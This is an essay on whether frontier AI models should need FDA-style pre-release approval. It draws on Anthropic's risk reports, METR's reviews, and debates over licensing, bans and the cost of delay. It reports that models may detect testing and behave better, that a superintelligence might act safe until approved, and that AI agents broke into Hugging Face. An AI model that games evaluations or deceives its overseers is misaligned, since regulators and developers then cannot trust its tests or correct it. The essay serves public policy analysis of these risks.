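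Drug trials also hurt people, but the volunteers have agreed to take part, and the FDA checks the plan before anyone takes the drug. Nobody had asked the owners of these computer systems for consent. An AI agency would therefore need to approve the conditions of risky tests in advance, including whether the model could reach the internet. *Certified Safe* calls for protected test environments. Anthropic's framework requires companies to secure their systems, but it does not require an agency to approve tests beforehand.

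Incident reports might not fill the gap. The framework counts an incident as critical if somebody steals or tampers with a model, a catastrophic danger materializes, a company's loss of control of a model kills or injures people, or a model deceives its developer in a way that seriously raises the risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably not count. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August, after its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it.

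### Can the tests show that a model is safe?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of its own models. The report is close to what Larkfield would have to submit under *Certified Safe*, because it builds an argument from separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behavior.

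METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

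If the company has to prove safety, as a drug company does, the regulator should refuse to approve a model like that. It would also have to refuse every similar model until the science improved, so the approval regime would work as a ban. If the regulator accepts METR's best guess, it can approve the model, but its approval means much less than the FDA's. The main reason for thinking the risk is low will also disappear as models become more capable.

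One cause of the uncertainty is that a model may be able to tell it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This problem has no equivalent in medicine, because a molecule behaves the same way in a clinical trial as it does in a patient's home. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that models could change suddenly as they get larger.

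METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report in May 2026, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Even with a clear rule, a regulator could still have had trouble deciding whether a model had broken it.

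### Making companies find out

The case for approval doesn't have to rest on existing tests, because AI companies that needed approval would have a strong reason to invent better ones. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's power over drug companies produced much of what doctors know about medicines. Companies paid for large trials and kept careful records because they could not sell their drugs otherwise. The FDA then did its own analysis, which sometimes contradicted the company's, and published much of the information. Over time, a profession grew up around testing drugs. Requiring approval for AI models would also give outside researchers more information to work with.

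METR's access to Anthropic has depended on the company's goodwill. The October review relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic later gave six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team and gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

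METR was free to give its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted as confidential most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA can refuse to approve a drug until it has seen everything it wants, while METR can only request information.

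This is a good argument for giving a regulator access to companies' records, but a weaker one for letting it veto any release. A law could require companies to open their records without making them wait for permission to release a model. The FDA's experience with follow-up studies supports AI Now's view that a regulator has the most leverage before release. AI Now accepts that the extra paperwork would make AI more expensive to develop, and that small companies might worry about rivals learning about their unfinished products.

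The proof of benefit that AI Now wants would be hard to define. Defining benefit is fairly simple in principle for a drug, because the company names a disease and the trial tests whether patients get better. The makers of general-purpose models rarely promise anything so specific. Heron might be excellent at programming, mediocre at law and useless for advising farmers. A model that scored well in the laboratory might not do as well in an office. And an employer could be satisfied with hiring software whether or not it treated applicants well.

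An agency could avoid the problem by asking only whether a model is safe, roughly as *Certified Safe* and Anthropic propose. But the FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, as it does with harsh cancer treatments. An agency that considered only a model's potential harms would have no reason to accept any risk, however useful the model was.

A model's benefit and danger sometimes come from the same ability. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers can use such a model to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to break in. A trial that proved the model effective would also have shown why it was dangerous.

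## How do people who attack the FDA justify strict rules for AI?

FDA critics who support strict rules for AI mostly argue that AI could do far more harm than any drug, that the victims would include people who never agreed to the risk, and that nobody could repair the damage. Only some of their arguments support licensing. Others support a ban, or delay by any available means.

Zvi Mowshowitz states both views most bluntly. In *AI #173*, a June 2026 issue of his newsletter, he repeated "FDA delenda est" and said that people should at least have a legal way around the agency. In the same issue, he welcomed Anthropic's plan to let the government block dangerous models but complained that it did not go nearly far enough.

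Scott Alexander is more moderate about both the FDA and AI. He has argued for widening the legal categories of supplements and experimental drugs rather than closing the FDA. After a 2023 debate on pausing AI development, he said he was willing to consider a temporary halt, perhaps until a regulator like the FDA was ready, though he did not entirely trust the government to do it well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the fish-oil story as an example in *Inadequate Equilibria*, wants a ban. His April 2026 post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that governments collect taxes at gunpoint. Yudkowsky first took this as a lesson in libertarianism, and he still considers himself an old-fashioned libertarian. But he now thinks that some uses of force differ from others in important ways, and he expects his fellow libertarians to roll their eyes at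 the distinction.

Two other people hold milder versions of both views, criticism of the FDA and support for strict AI rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the FDA to work faster. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects to most regulation rather than to the FDA in particular.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Libertarians think adults have a right to take risks with their own health. They can attack the FDA on those grounds and still support strict rules for AI, because the victims of an epidemic started with an AI model's help would not have chosen the risk.

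Ball gives an economic version of this argument in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from May 2026. He imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. If the chance of such an attack were 1 percent a year, the expected damage would be $50 billion a year, but the company's owners would expect to lose only $8 billion, so they would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Drug companies can usually pay for more of the harm they do. Merck settled most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx for $4.85 billion in 2007 and stayed in business.

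The same principle applies to some drugs. Heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which infect people who never took them. An FDA critic who argues from consent should therefore accept tighter control of antibiotics than of sleeping pills.

Delay harms bystanders too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that holding back a frontier model could slow progress throughout the economy and do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease. These bystanders have not consented either, so the argument depends on which harm is larger.

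It is also unclear whether a license is the right remedy. Economists usually want whoever harms outsiders to pay for the damage, for instance by buying insurance. That works badly for a $5 trillion disaster, which no insurer could cover, so there is a reasonable case for checking the model beforehand. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the danger to bystanders also weakens the case for a national agency, because a foreign model can harm Americans too.

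### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The FDA's critics can tolerate more bad drugs on the market partly because doctors notice the harm and the company withdraws the drug. If an AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to notice the harm or withdraw the model. In his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one try at building artificial superintelligence (ASI) safely, which is the "curse" of the title. ASI means a machine much more capable than people at nearly everything.

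An error rate that would be excellent for medicines would be disastrous for AI models. If 1 percent of new drugs turned out to be dangerous, the FDA could withdraw them and patients would keep the other 99 percent. If each new AI model had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 50 percent chance of surviving 69 releases.

Alexander thinks the danger is much larger than that. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he estimates a 20 percent chance that the first AIs capable of eliminating humanity, whatever people did to stop them, will want to do so. He would put the chance at 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage.

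Even if those AIs spare humanity, Alexander sees a 30 percent chance of some other permanent loss, for example because a cruel regime controls them. His figures imply a 44 percent chance of an irreversible disaster (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). American drug law grew out of smaller disasters, but he sees only a 50 percent chance that a smaller AI disaster will frighten people into action first.

These are one person's opinions, not results from a data set or formula. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neil Chilson, a lawyer at the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, criticizes them in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). He calls their claim extraordinary and complains that they support it with a chain of hypothetical reasoning instead of extraordinary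 evidence.

That is a fair complaint about people who are nearly certain of doom. It is weaker against Alexander's position, because a 1 percent risk of extinction would still justify more caution than any drug does. But supporters of strict rules then have to say how small a risk they would ignore, since people can imagine a fatal outcome for many technologies.

The harm from going without AI might also be irreversible. Alexander wrote in 2023 that he saw a more than 50 percent chance that, without AI, humanity would within a century either be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or be sinking into poverty and misrule. A reader checked his links and found that they came nowhere near supporting this forecast. Alexander concluded from the forecast that pauses should be short and carefully designed.

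The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to check a model before its release, or even before its training, instead of relying on recalls and lawsuits. But it supports licensing only if the tests work, because an agency that couldn't tell a safe model from a fatal one would have to refuse both.

### When a slow regulator is useful

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that this was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky began the announcement by saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims.

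Later that month, a LessWrong user who took this seriously proposed an "FDA for Artificial Intelligence". The user admitted to barely knowing how to use a computer, but had read Alexander on the FDA. They argued that regulation had a terrible record of helping consumers but was very good at stopping things, which was what the world needed if AI was about to kill everyone. They guessed there was at least a 5 percent chance that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would hold off human-level AI indefinitely.

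People who write drug laws have to word them carefully, because a bad clause might accidentally outlaw insulin. This author wanted an AI law to be badly worded, and to cover job losses, racial bias, and whatever else either party disliked, because the paperwork would take up time that companies would otherwise spend building a superintelligence. The author expected China to copy the American rules, as governments often do, but thought that even if China carried on, a few extra years of life would be worth having.

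A commenter called Aiyen begged the author not to go ahead. Aiyen expected the regulator to obstruct safety research too, at least when the research required building something. Another reader argued that Google's DeepMind could easily handle the paperwork, and that the law might outlaw MIRI's work instead.

Aiyen's other objections drew on Alexander's and Mowshowitz's writing about the FDA. Aiyen argued that officials have at least a rough idea of what a safe medicine is but would understand AI much less well. Aiyen also argued that if the FDA was willing to let patients die for political convenience, similar officials could not be trusted with a technology that might give them unlimited power.

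The author replied that if Pfizer were nearly certain to develop a pill that would instantly wipe out humanity, the FDA's worst habits would be virtues. The author accepted that slowing Pfizer down might deprive the world of a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and that an AI regulator might do the same, but thought it would still be worth it. Another participant answered Aiyen's worry about power by pointing out that a regulator can delay a company's product without being able to seize it and run it.

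The analogy depends on the assumption that the pill is nearly certain to exist. The author started from the belief that humanity had almost no chance of survival, and at those odds almost any change looks attractive.

Alexander made a calmer version of the argument in 2023. He wrote that regulators predictably err by blocking many good things along with the bad ones. American medicines are mostly safe and fairly effective, but by his account hundreds of thousands of people die because of delays. San Francisco likewise avoids bad housing by approving hardly any housing at all. If an AI regulator behaved the same way, progress might become very slow, but the AI would be safe. He thought this would be a depressing trade-off if the worst AI could do was send more spam, but perhaps an acceptable one if AI could destroy the world.

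Another of his examples, nuclear power, is partly wrong. He wrote that the United States had not had a major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, because the commission had prevented anyone from building a plant until 2023. But a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors with earlier construction permits opened after 1975. Regulators also make the mistake of being too lenient, as the FDA did when it approved Vioxx and aducanumab and the FAA did when it approved the 737 MAX.

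The FDA's caution might not carry over to AI, because officials would face different pressures. Nobody would be left to punish an official who approved a model that killed everyone. If officials blocked a model, though, the company would complain loudly, and so would its investors and any generals worried about China.

Even if this argument works, it supports delay rather than licensing. Someone who wants a regulator only to obstruct AI development doesn't need its tests to be accurate, and would consider the agency a failure if it quickly approved safe models.

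### Bad regulation or none at all

Some critics of the FDA extend their criticism to AI regulation. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer and the son of Alex Tabarrok, thinks Alexander's ideas for reforming the FDA are too timid. He would limit the agency's compulsory powers to labeling, so that companies could sell drugs regardless of whether it thought they worked. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he argued that governments are poorly suited to preventing extinction because nearly all of the harm would fall outside their borders and after the next election. Governments also want AI for weapons and policing. He pointed out that they built enormous nuclear arsenals while cracking down on civilian nuclear power stations.

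Tabarrok also doubted that campaigners could control what politicians did with their warnings. One of his examples was the 2023 Senate hearing, where Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Another was the National Environmental Policy Act, a triumph of the 1970s environmental movement, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. According to Tabarrok, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, so it slows the replacement of fossil fuels.

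Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied in frustration that people who wanted AI regulation, including Yudkowsky, knew all about the failures of government. He said they thought regulation often went wrong but that the world would be in even more danger without it. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that they had thought about it enough. He had seen hardly any serious writing on how regulation could make an AI catastrophe more likely, for example through regulatory capture. Governments might also be worse than companies at keeping AI under control, and very strict rules might lead to a totalitarian state. Ngo quoted advice from another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because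 humanity's best hope is that they are mistaken.

Ngo added that people who put the risk at 10 percent might no longer be natural allies of people who put it above 80 percent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose strict controls would halve the danger from AI but add a 7 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall to about 47 percent for someone who starts at 80 percent, but rise to about 12 percent for someone who starts at 10 percent.

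Kokotajlo agreed about capture. He recalled telling Ngo that it was the most likely outcome and that it made him wonder whether his own work was doing any good, so he did not want more AI regulation in general. At minimum, he wanted a rule requiring companies to publish what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems have the intended goals and limits. Publishing capabilities would prevent anyone from developing human-level AI in secret. At the other extreme, he would have put all such research into a single United Nations project, with member countries voting on each major training run.

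He was more worried about the popular ideas in between, which centered on testing models and fixing whatever problems the tests found. He feared they would end up restricting everyone except the largest companies, and he had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. A simple pause appealed to him because companies would have fewer details to corrupt, though he thought they were too powerful to let it happen.

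One reader asked why anyone who distrusts politicians for planning only as far as the next election would trust companies that plan only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausted land sells for less. Share prices give companies the same incentive to think ahead. But a share price reflects only what the owners stand to lose, and Ball's example shows that this can be much smaller than the damage to everybody else.

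Kokotajlo is right that a flawed rule can be better than none, but that is a weak argument for any particular rule. It gives little support to licensing, which resembles the complicated arrangements he thought companies could most easily capture.

### An exception for catastrophes

Ball shares most of Tabarrok's suspicion of the state. He opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules about discrimination and misinformation, and wants to repeal entire areas of existing law. He opposes pauses and bans, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. But he makes an exception for rules about catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage done by people who misuse AI.

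Ball gives three reasons for the exception besides the gap between what a company can lose and the harm it can do. Large-scale death and destruction are bad, national defense is a basic purpose of the state, and governments will intervene whether libertarians like it or not. He thinks the last may be the most important. He expects security officials to try to keep a model for themselves once they realize it could help attack hospitals and power plants. Libertarians who deny the danger will then have no say. He would rather write narrow rules in advance, with private institutions standing between the government and the AI companies.

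In June 2026 Ball illustrated this fear with *Leviathan Waking*, a parable about a country that has no FDA and whose officials boast that they don't license drugs. A company announces a cancer cure that is lethal at slightly too high a dose, and the nervous government invites drug makers to show it their safety data voluntarily. The company has already done its own safety study, so it treats the invitation as optional and releases the drug. After a few patients suffer severe side effects, the voluntary scheme turns into government control.

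Ball's practical argument also applies to drugs. If voters will always demand a regulator after something like the 1937 poisonings, libertarians should try to design a modest and competent FDA instead of calling for its destruction ("FDA delenda est").

Mowshowitz supports a broader exception than Ball because he does take extinction seriously. He set out his conditions in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, written in May 2026 after reports that the White House might start vetting models before their release. Prior restraint means that the government bans a release in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks it would be good, and eventually necessary, if it covered only the largest models from the leading companies and followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse.

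He acknowledged that this would delay the public's access to useful AI, let well-connected companies get it early and manipulate the system, and give foreigners less reason to depend on American models. He expected the White House's approach to be worse because officials would make up the rules as they went along, so companies could neither plan for them nor be sure of fair treatment. He blamed people who had shouted down more careful proposals as premature. He agreed that some were, but argued that with a technology that improves exponentially, any rule will come either too early or too late.

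This supports licensing, but only if the license is a good one. Defenders of the FDA can say the same about drugs, and Friedman's reply about the barking cat would apply here too. Mowshowitz partly agrees with Friedman, since he predicts that by default the government will do it badly. The exception could also grow, because "catastrophic" can be interpreted broadly. An agency set up to stop cyberattacks on power plants could later decide that misinformation is a catastrophe too.

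### Faster approval for drugs, slower for models

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Amodei, calls for both more regulation of AI and faster regulation of medicine. It argues that frontier models should have to pass outside tests and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. It also argues that drugs discovered with AI's help should reach patients sooner.

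Amodei worries more about too little regulation of AI itself and too much regulation of the things people make with it. He thinks AI creates new dangers faster than Congress can pass laws. The drug approval system is well established, but its designers expected a slow supply of new drugs, most of which would fail. If AI produces many more drugs, and better ones, the FDA could become the bottleneck.

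He did not always want binding rules for AI. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the dangers were too unclear for a law to target. A company could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that hardly mattered and miss the biggest risks, which he says had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. So the company supported disclosure laws first. The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview convinced him that at least one danger had become clear enough to regulate. This position is more cautious about regulating than the argument from irreversibility supports, since waiting for a danger to become clear is risky if the first clear example might be fatal.

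For drugs, Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, dose-finding studies and control groups. He also wants them to develop more surrogate endpoints, especially for aging and neurodegenerative diseases. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the current system, partly because it is based on the assumption they probably don't work.

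If AI does improve the drugs that enter trials, there is a good case for loosening that assumption. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation, the best standard of proof became much looser as the share of drugs that work rose. More powerful drugs also need smaller trials, because doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to roughly a quarter.

But a smaller trial can still take years. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* says Amodei confused trial success rates with trial speed in an interview. Better drugs would raise the share of drugs that succeed in human trials, now about 10 percent, without necessarily making the trials faster. The article adds that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design much better drugs. So the FDA could help most by making it easier to start those studies.

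Two of Amodei's proposals are also in tension. He wants the government to test AI models because nobody can yet be sure how they will behave, but he also wants the FDA to prepare to rely on the models' predictions about drugs. Researchers use clinical trials to find out whether such predictions are right. Aducanumab, which cleared amyloid from the brain without clearly helping patients, shows how surrogate endpoints for brain disease can mislead.

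Another reason to treat the two areas differently, Alexander suggests, is that AI rules might cost much less than clinical trials. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critic's reply to one of his essays, Alexander estimates that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. The critic objects that this counts the testing but not how much a company slows down when its engineers have to coordinate with evaluators. A license that took months to get would also cost more than the rules Alexander had in mind.

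Amodei's argument leads more directly to an approval regime than the others do. He wants regulators to test individual models for specific dangers and approve the safe ones. Opponents suspect him of self-interest, because Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than its smaller rivals.

### A ban instead of a license

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of testing would fail when it mattered most. As Alexander explained in 2023, a superintelligent AI might understand that officials were examining it and behave well until they approved it. It might also be dangerous enough to do its damage from inside the test environment, before officials had made a decision. Yudkowsky therefore wants to stop anyone from building such a system.

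In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. In their book, he and Nate Soares propose an international authority to monitor anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Soares disliked Amodei's essay, saying it had only a throwaway line about losing control of AI. He thought such mild, hedged proposals helped keep the public calm when it should be alarmed.

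One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had been reluctant to regulate AI like drugs because he considered the FDA sclerotic. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The break-in led him to decide that AI was more like nuclear power, for which he thought onerous rules were worthwhile, and he called for an indefinite pause.

A ban does not require a reliable safety test, but other countries would have to join in. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, pointed out that banning AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Training methods and chips also keep improving, so a ban on large data centers might eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

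The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a worldwide ban would need a world government to enforce it, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett worried that a pause might become permanent by accident. Some temporary bans have become permanent law, though scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species.

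Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly. He wrote that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep to them, and that voters who disliked AI would still revolt if a ban threatened their laptops. In 2026 he defended a plan to restrict specialized AI chips. The plan might also limit ordinary computers if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double. Many of his readers were unconvinced. One said he hated the idea of the government controlling what his own computer could do, which is similar to how libertarians talk about medicine.

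Alexander does not want the United States to stop alone. In *Open Thread 427* he complained that the debate kept getting stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. He estimated a 15 percent chance that immediate talks with China would produce a well-designed pause, and a 40 percent chance of one at some point before AI becomes unstoppable. He has also considered combining a pause with licensing, so that development would stop until an agency was ready to judge new models. That would address the complaint that nobody yet knows how to test them, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to fool the agency no matter how long the agency has had to prepare.

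## Does the invisible graveyard also count against delaying AI?

Critics of the FDA estimate how many people a delay killed by multiplying the lives a drug would save each year by the years patients waited for it. About 60 million people die every year, mostly from disease and old age. By the same arithmetic, if a sufficiently capable AI could prevent all those deaths, a regulator who delayed it for a year would add about 60 million people to the invisible graveyard. But the same AI might kill everyone, and an extra year of safety work might make that less likely.

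Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo compared the two dangers in April 2024, in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay against AI regulation. Barnett said that rules that held AI back could cause the early deaths of people alive now, including his own family and friends. He had no strong urge to sacrifice them for what he saw as a slightly better chance that the human species would survive. Kokotajlo asked whether he would accept a one-year pause but not a ten-year one. Barnett replied that it depended on what the year achieved. About 0.7 percent of people died each year before the pandemic, so to be worthwhile, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo agreed that this was "the number to beat" for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today.

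Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about whether a pause would lower the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause, timed for when companies reach human-level AI, would improve humanity's chances by at least ten points, roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett thought the whole risk was not much more than 10 percent, so he found it hard to believe that any policy could lower it by that much. He thought a pause might plausibly pass the 0.7-point threshold, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

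### The price of a delay

Barnett's figure assumes that AI would end all deaths. A more general version is:

required risk reduction = yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent × length of delay

The table applies this formula with a death rate of 0.7 percent. "Risk" here means the risk that AI kills everyone, and the results are in percentage points.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
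|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.058 | 0.0058 |
| 90 days | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| One year | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Ten years | 7 | 0.7 |

When the danger is high, the formula overstates how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If AI would prevent all deaths, the correction is to multiply the result by the chance that AI turns out to be safe. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowers that risk by 0.35 percentage points.

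The starting risk also limits what a delay can achieve. On these terms, a year's delay has to remove about a sixteenth of the danger to be worthwhile if the starting risk is 10 percent, and about 70 percent of it if the risk is 1 percent. Below about 0.7 percent, a year's delay could not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

AI is unlikely to prevent all deaths as soon as it arrives. New treatments have to go through clinical trials, and doctors can then be slow to adopt them, as they were with beta blockers. If the trials take a fixed time, they don't reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying AI, since a drug that enters trials 90 days late will reach patients 90 days late. But if AI designs drugs faster than hospitals can test them, delaying the AI by 90 days would mostly shorten the queue for trials. Critics who think the FDA is the main obstacle to new medicines should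 therefore expect a short delay to AI to cause fewer deaths than the table suggests.

### Delaying one model

Requiring a license would delay a new model while people kept using the models already on sale. The deaths to count against the delay are therefore only those the new model would prevent beyond what the old ones do.

Suppose the new model would prevent an extra 1 percent of all deaths, which is a lot for a single release. A 90-day review would then lead to about 140,000 more deaths, the same expected number as a 1 in 58,000 chance of killing everyone. If the review reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, it would save lives on balance. It could also offset those deaths by making smaller disasters less likely, for example by lowering the chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by 1.4 percentage points.

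The total also depends on what companies do during the review. If they can use an unapproved model to build its successor, the public gets each model 90 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. Making them wait for approval before starting on the next model gives more protection against accidents inside the company, but four reviews in a row would then set AI back by almost a year.

### Years of life and future people

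Counting deaths gives the same weight to the death of a 90-year-old and a 9-year-old. An alternative is to count the years of life lost. Suppose AI could cure diseases without slowing aging, and each person it saved would live another ten years on average. In an extinction, the average person would lose about 40 years. A year's delay would then need to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.7 × 10/40, or about 0.18 percentage points. But if AI could stop aging, old and young people would both lose centuries by dying before it arrived, and the required reduction would rise back to about 0.7 points.

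Whether a delay is in someone's interest also depends on their age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is worth it to them if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.07 percentage points. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying that year would need a reduction of nearly 10 points, if AI could save them. Kokotajlo thought his one-year pause would be justified even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer.

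Counting people not yet born changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled nearby galaxies. His most cautious figure was that every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Losing 1 percent of a billion-year future is as bad as starting it 10 million years late, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.0000001 percentage points.

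In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that this does not apply to AI, because an asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed humanity would still be there and could settle the galaxies itself. He would therefore count the catastrophe as the death of 8 billion people and weigh it against the billions whom AI could help. Some critics reply that AI might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of it would be worth nothing. He thinks this wrongly assumes that only biological brains can matter morally. Even if he is right about that, an AI that had killed everyone might fill the universe with things that nobody today would value.

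Delaying AI can also endanger future generations if AI would protect them from another threat, such as nuclear war. Binder (2021) weighs the two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be rational. Alexander's poorly supported forecast of a better than even chance of disaster without AI comes to about 0.7 percent a year when spread evenly over a century, so even someone who cared only about the distant future would arrive at Barnett's number. A lower forecast would justify longer delays.

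In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument in *Astronomical Waste* would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now alive, a policy no democracy could adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the case for caution weakens if only existing people count. They benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives while they are alive, so they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works this out in detail. It compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

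The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years on average. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

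These limits don't show whether to delay, because they come from comparing launching only with never launching. Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The left column gives the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
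|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is very high. If it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work.

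The shorter waiting times depend on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom has them die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most deaths come late in life. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(death rate before AI − death rate after AI) ÷ (death rate before AI + speed of safety progress)

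Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year (a speed of 0.105 in the formula). With Bostrom's death rate, the launch should come when the risk reaches 18.6 percent, after eight months. With a death rate of 1 percent, slightly above today's to allow for people getting older, the launch should come when the risk reaches 8 percent, after eight to nine years. Correcting the death rate alone therefore turns a brief pause into a long one, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

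Several of Bostrom's other results depend on how people value their own futures. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after AI would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

The results most relevant to licensing come from a version in which safety progress speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one example, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5 percent when the system is ready, and 1.3 years if it is 20 percent. Bostrom advises moving quickly toward human-level AI and then being prepared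 to slow down before releasing it widely. A review before release would put the delay in roughly the right place, though an early model that poses little danger would not need one.

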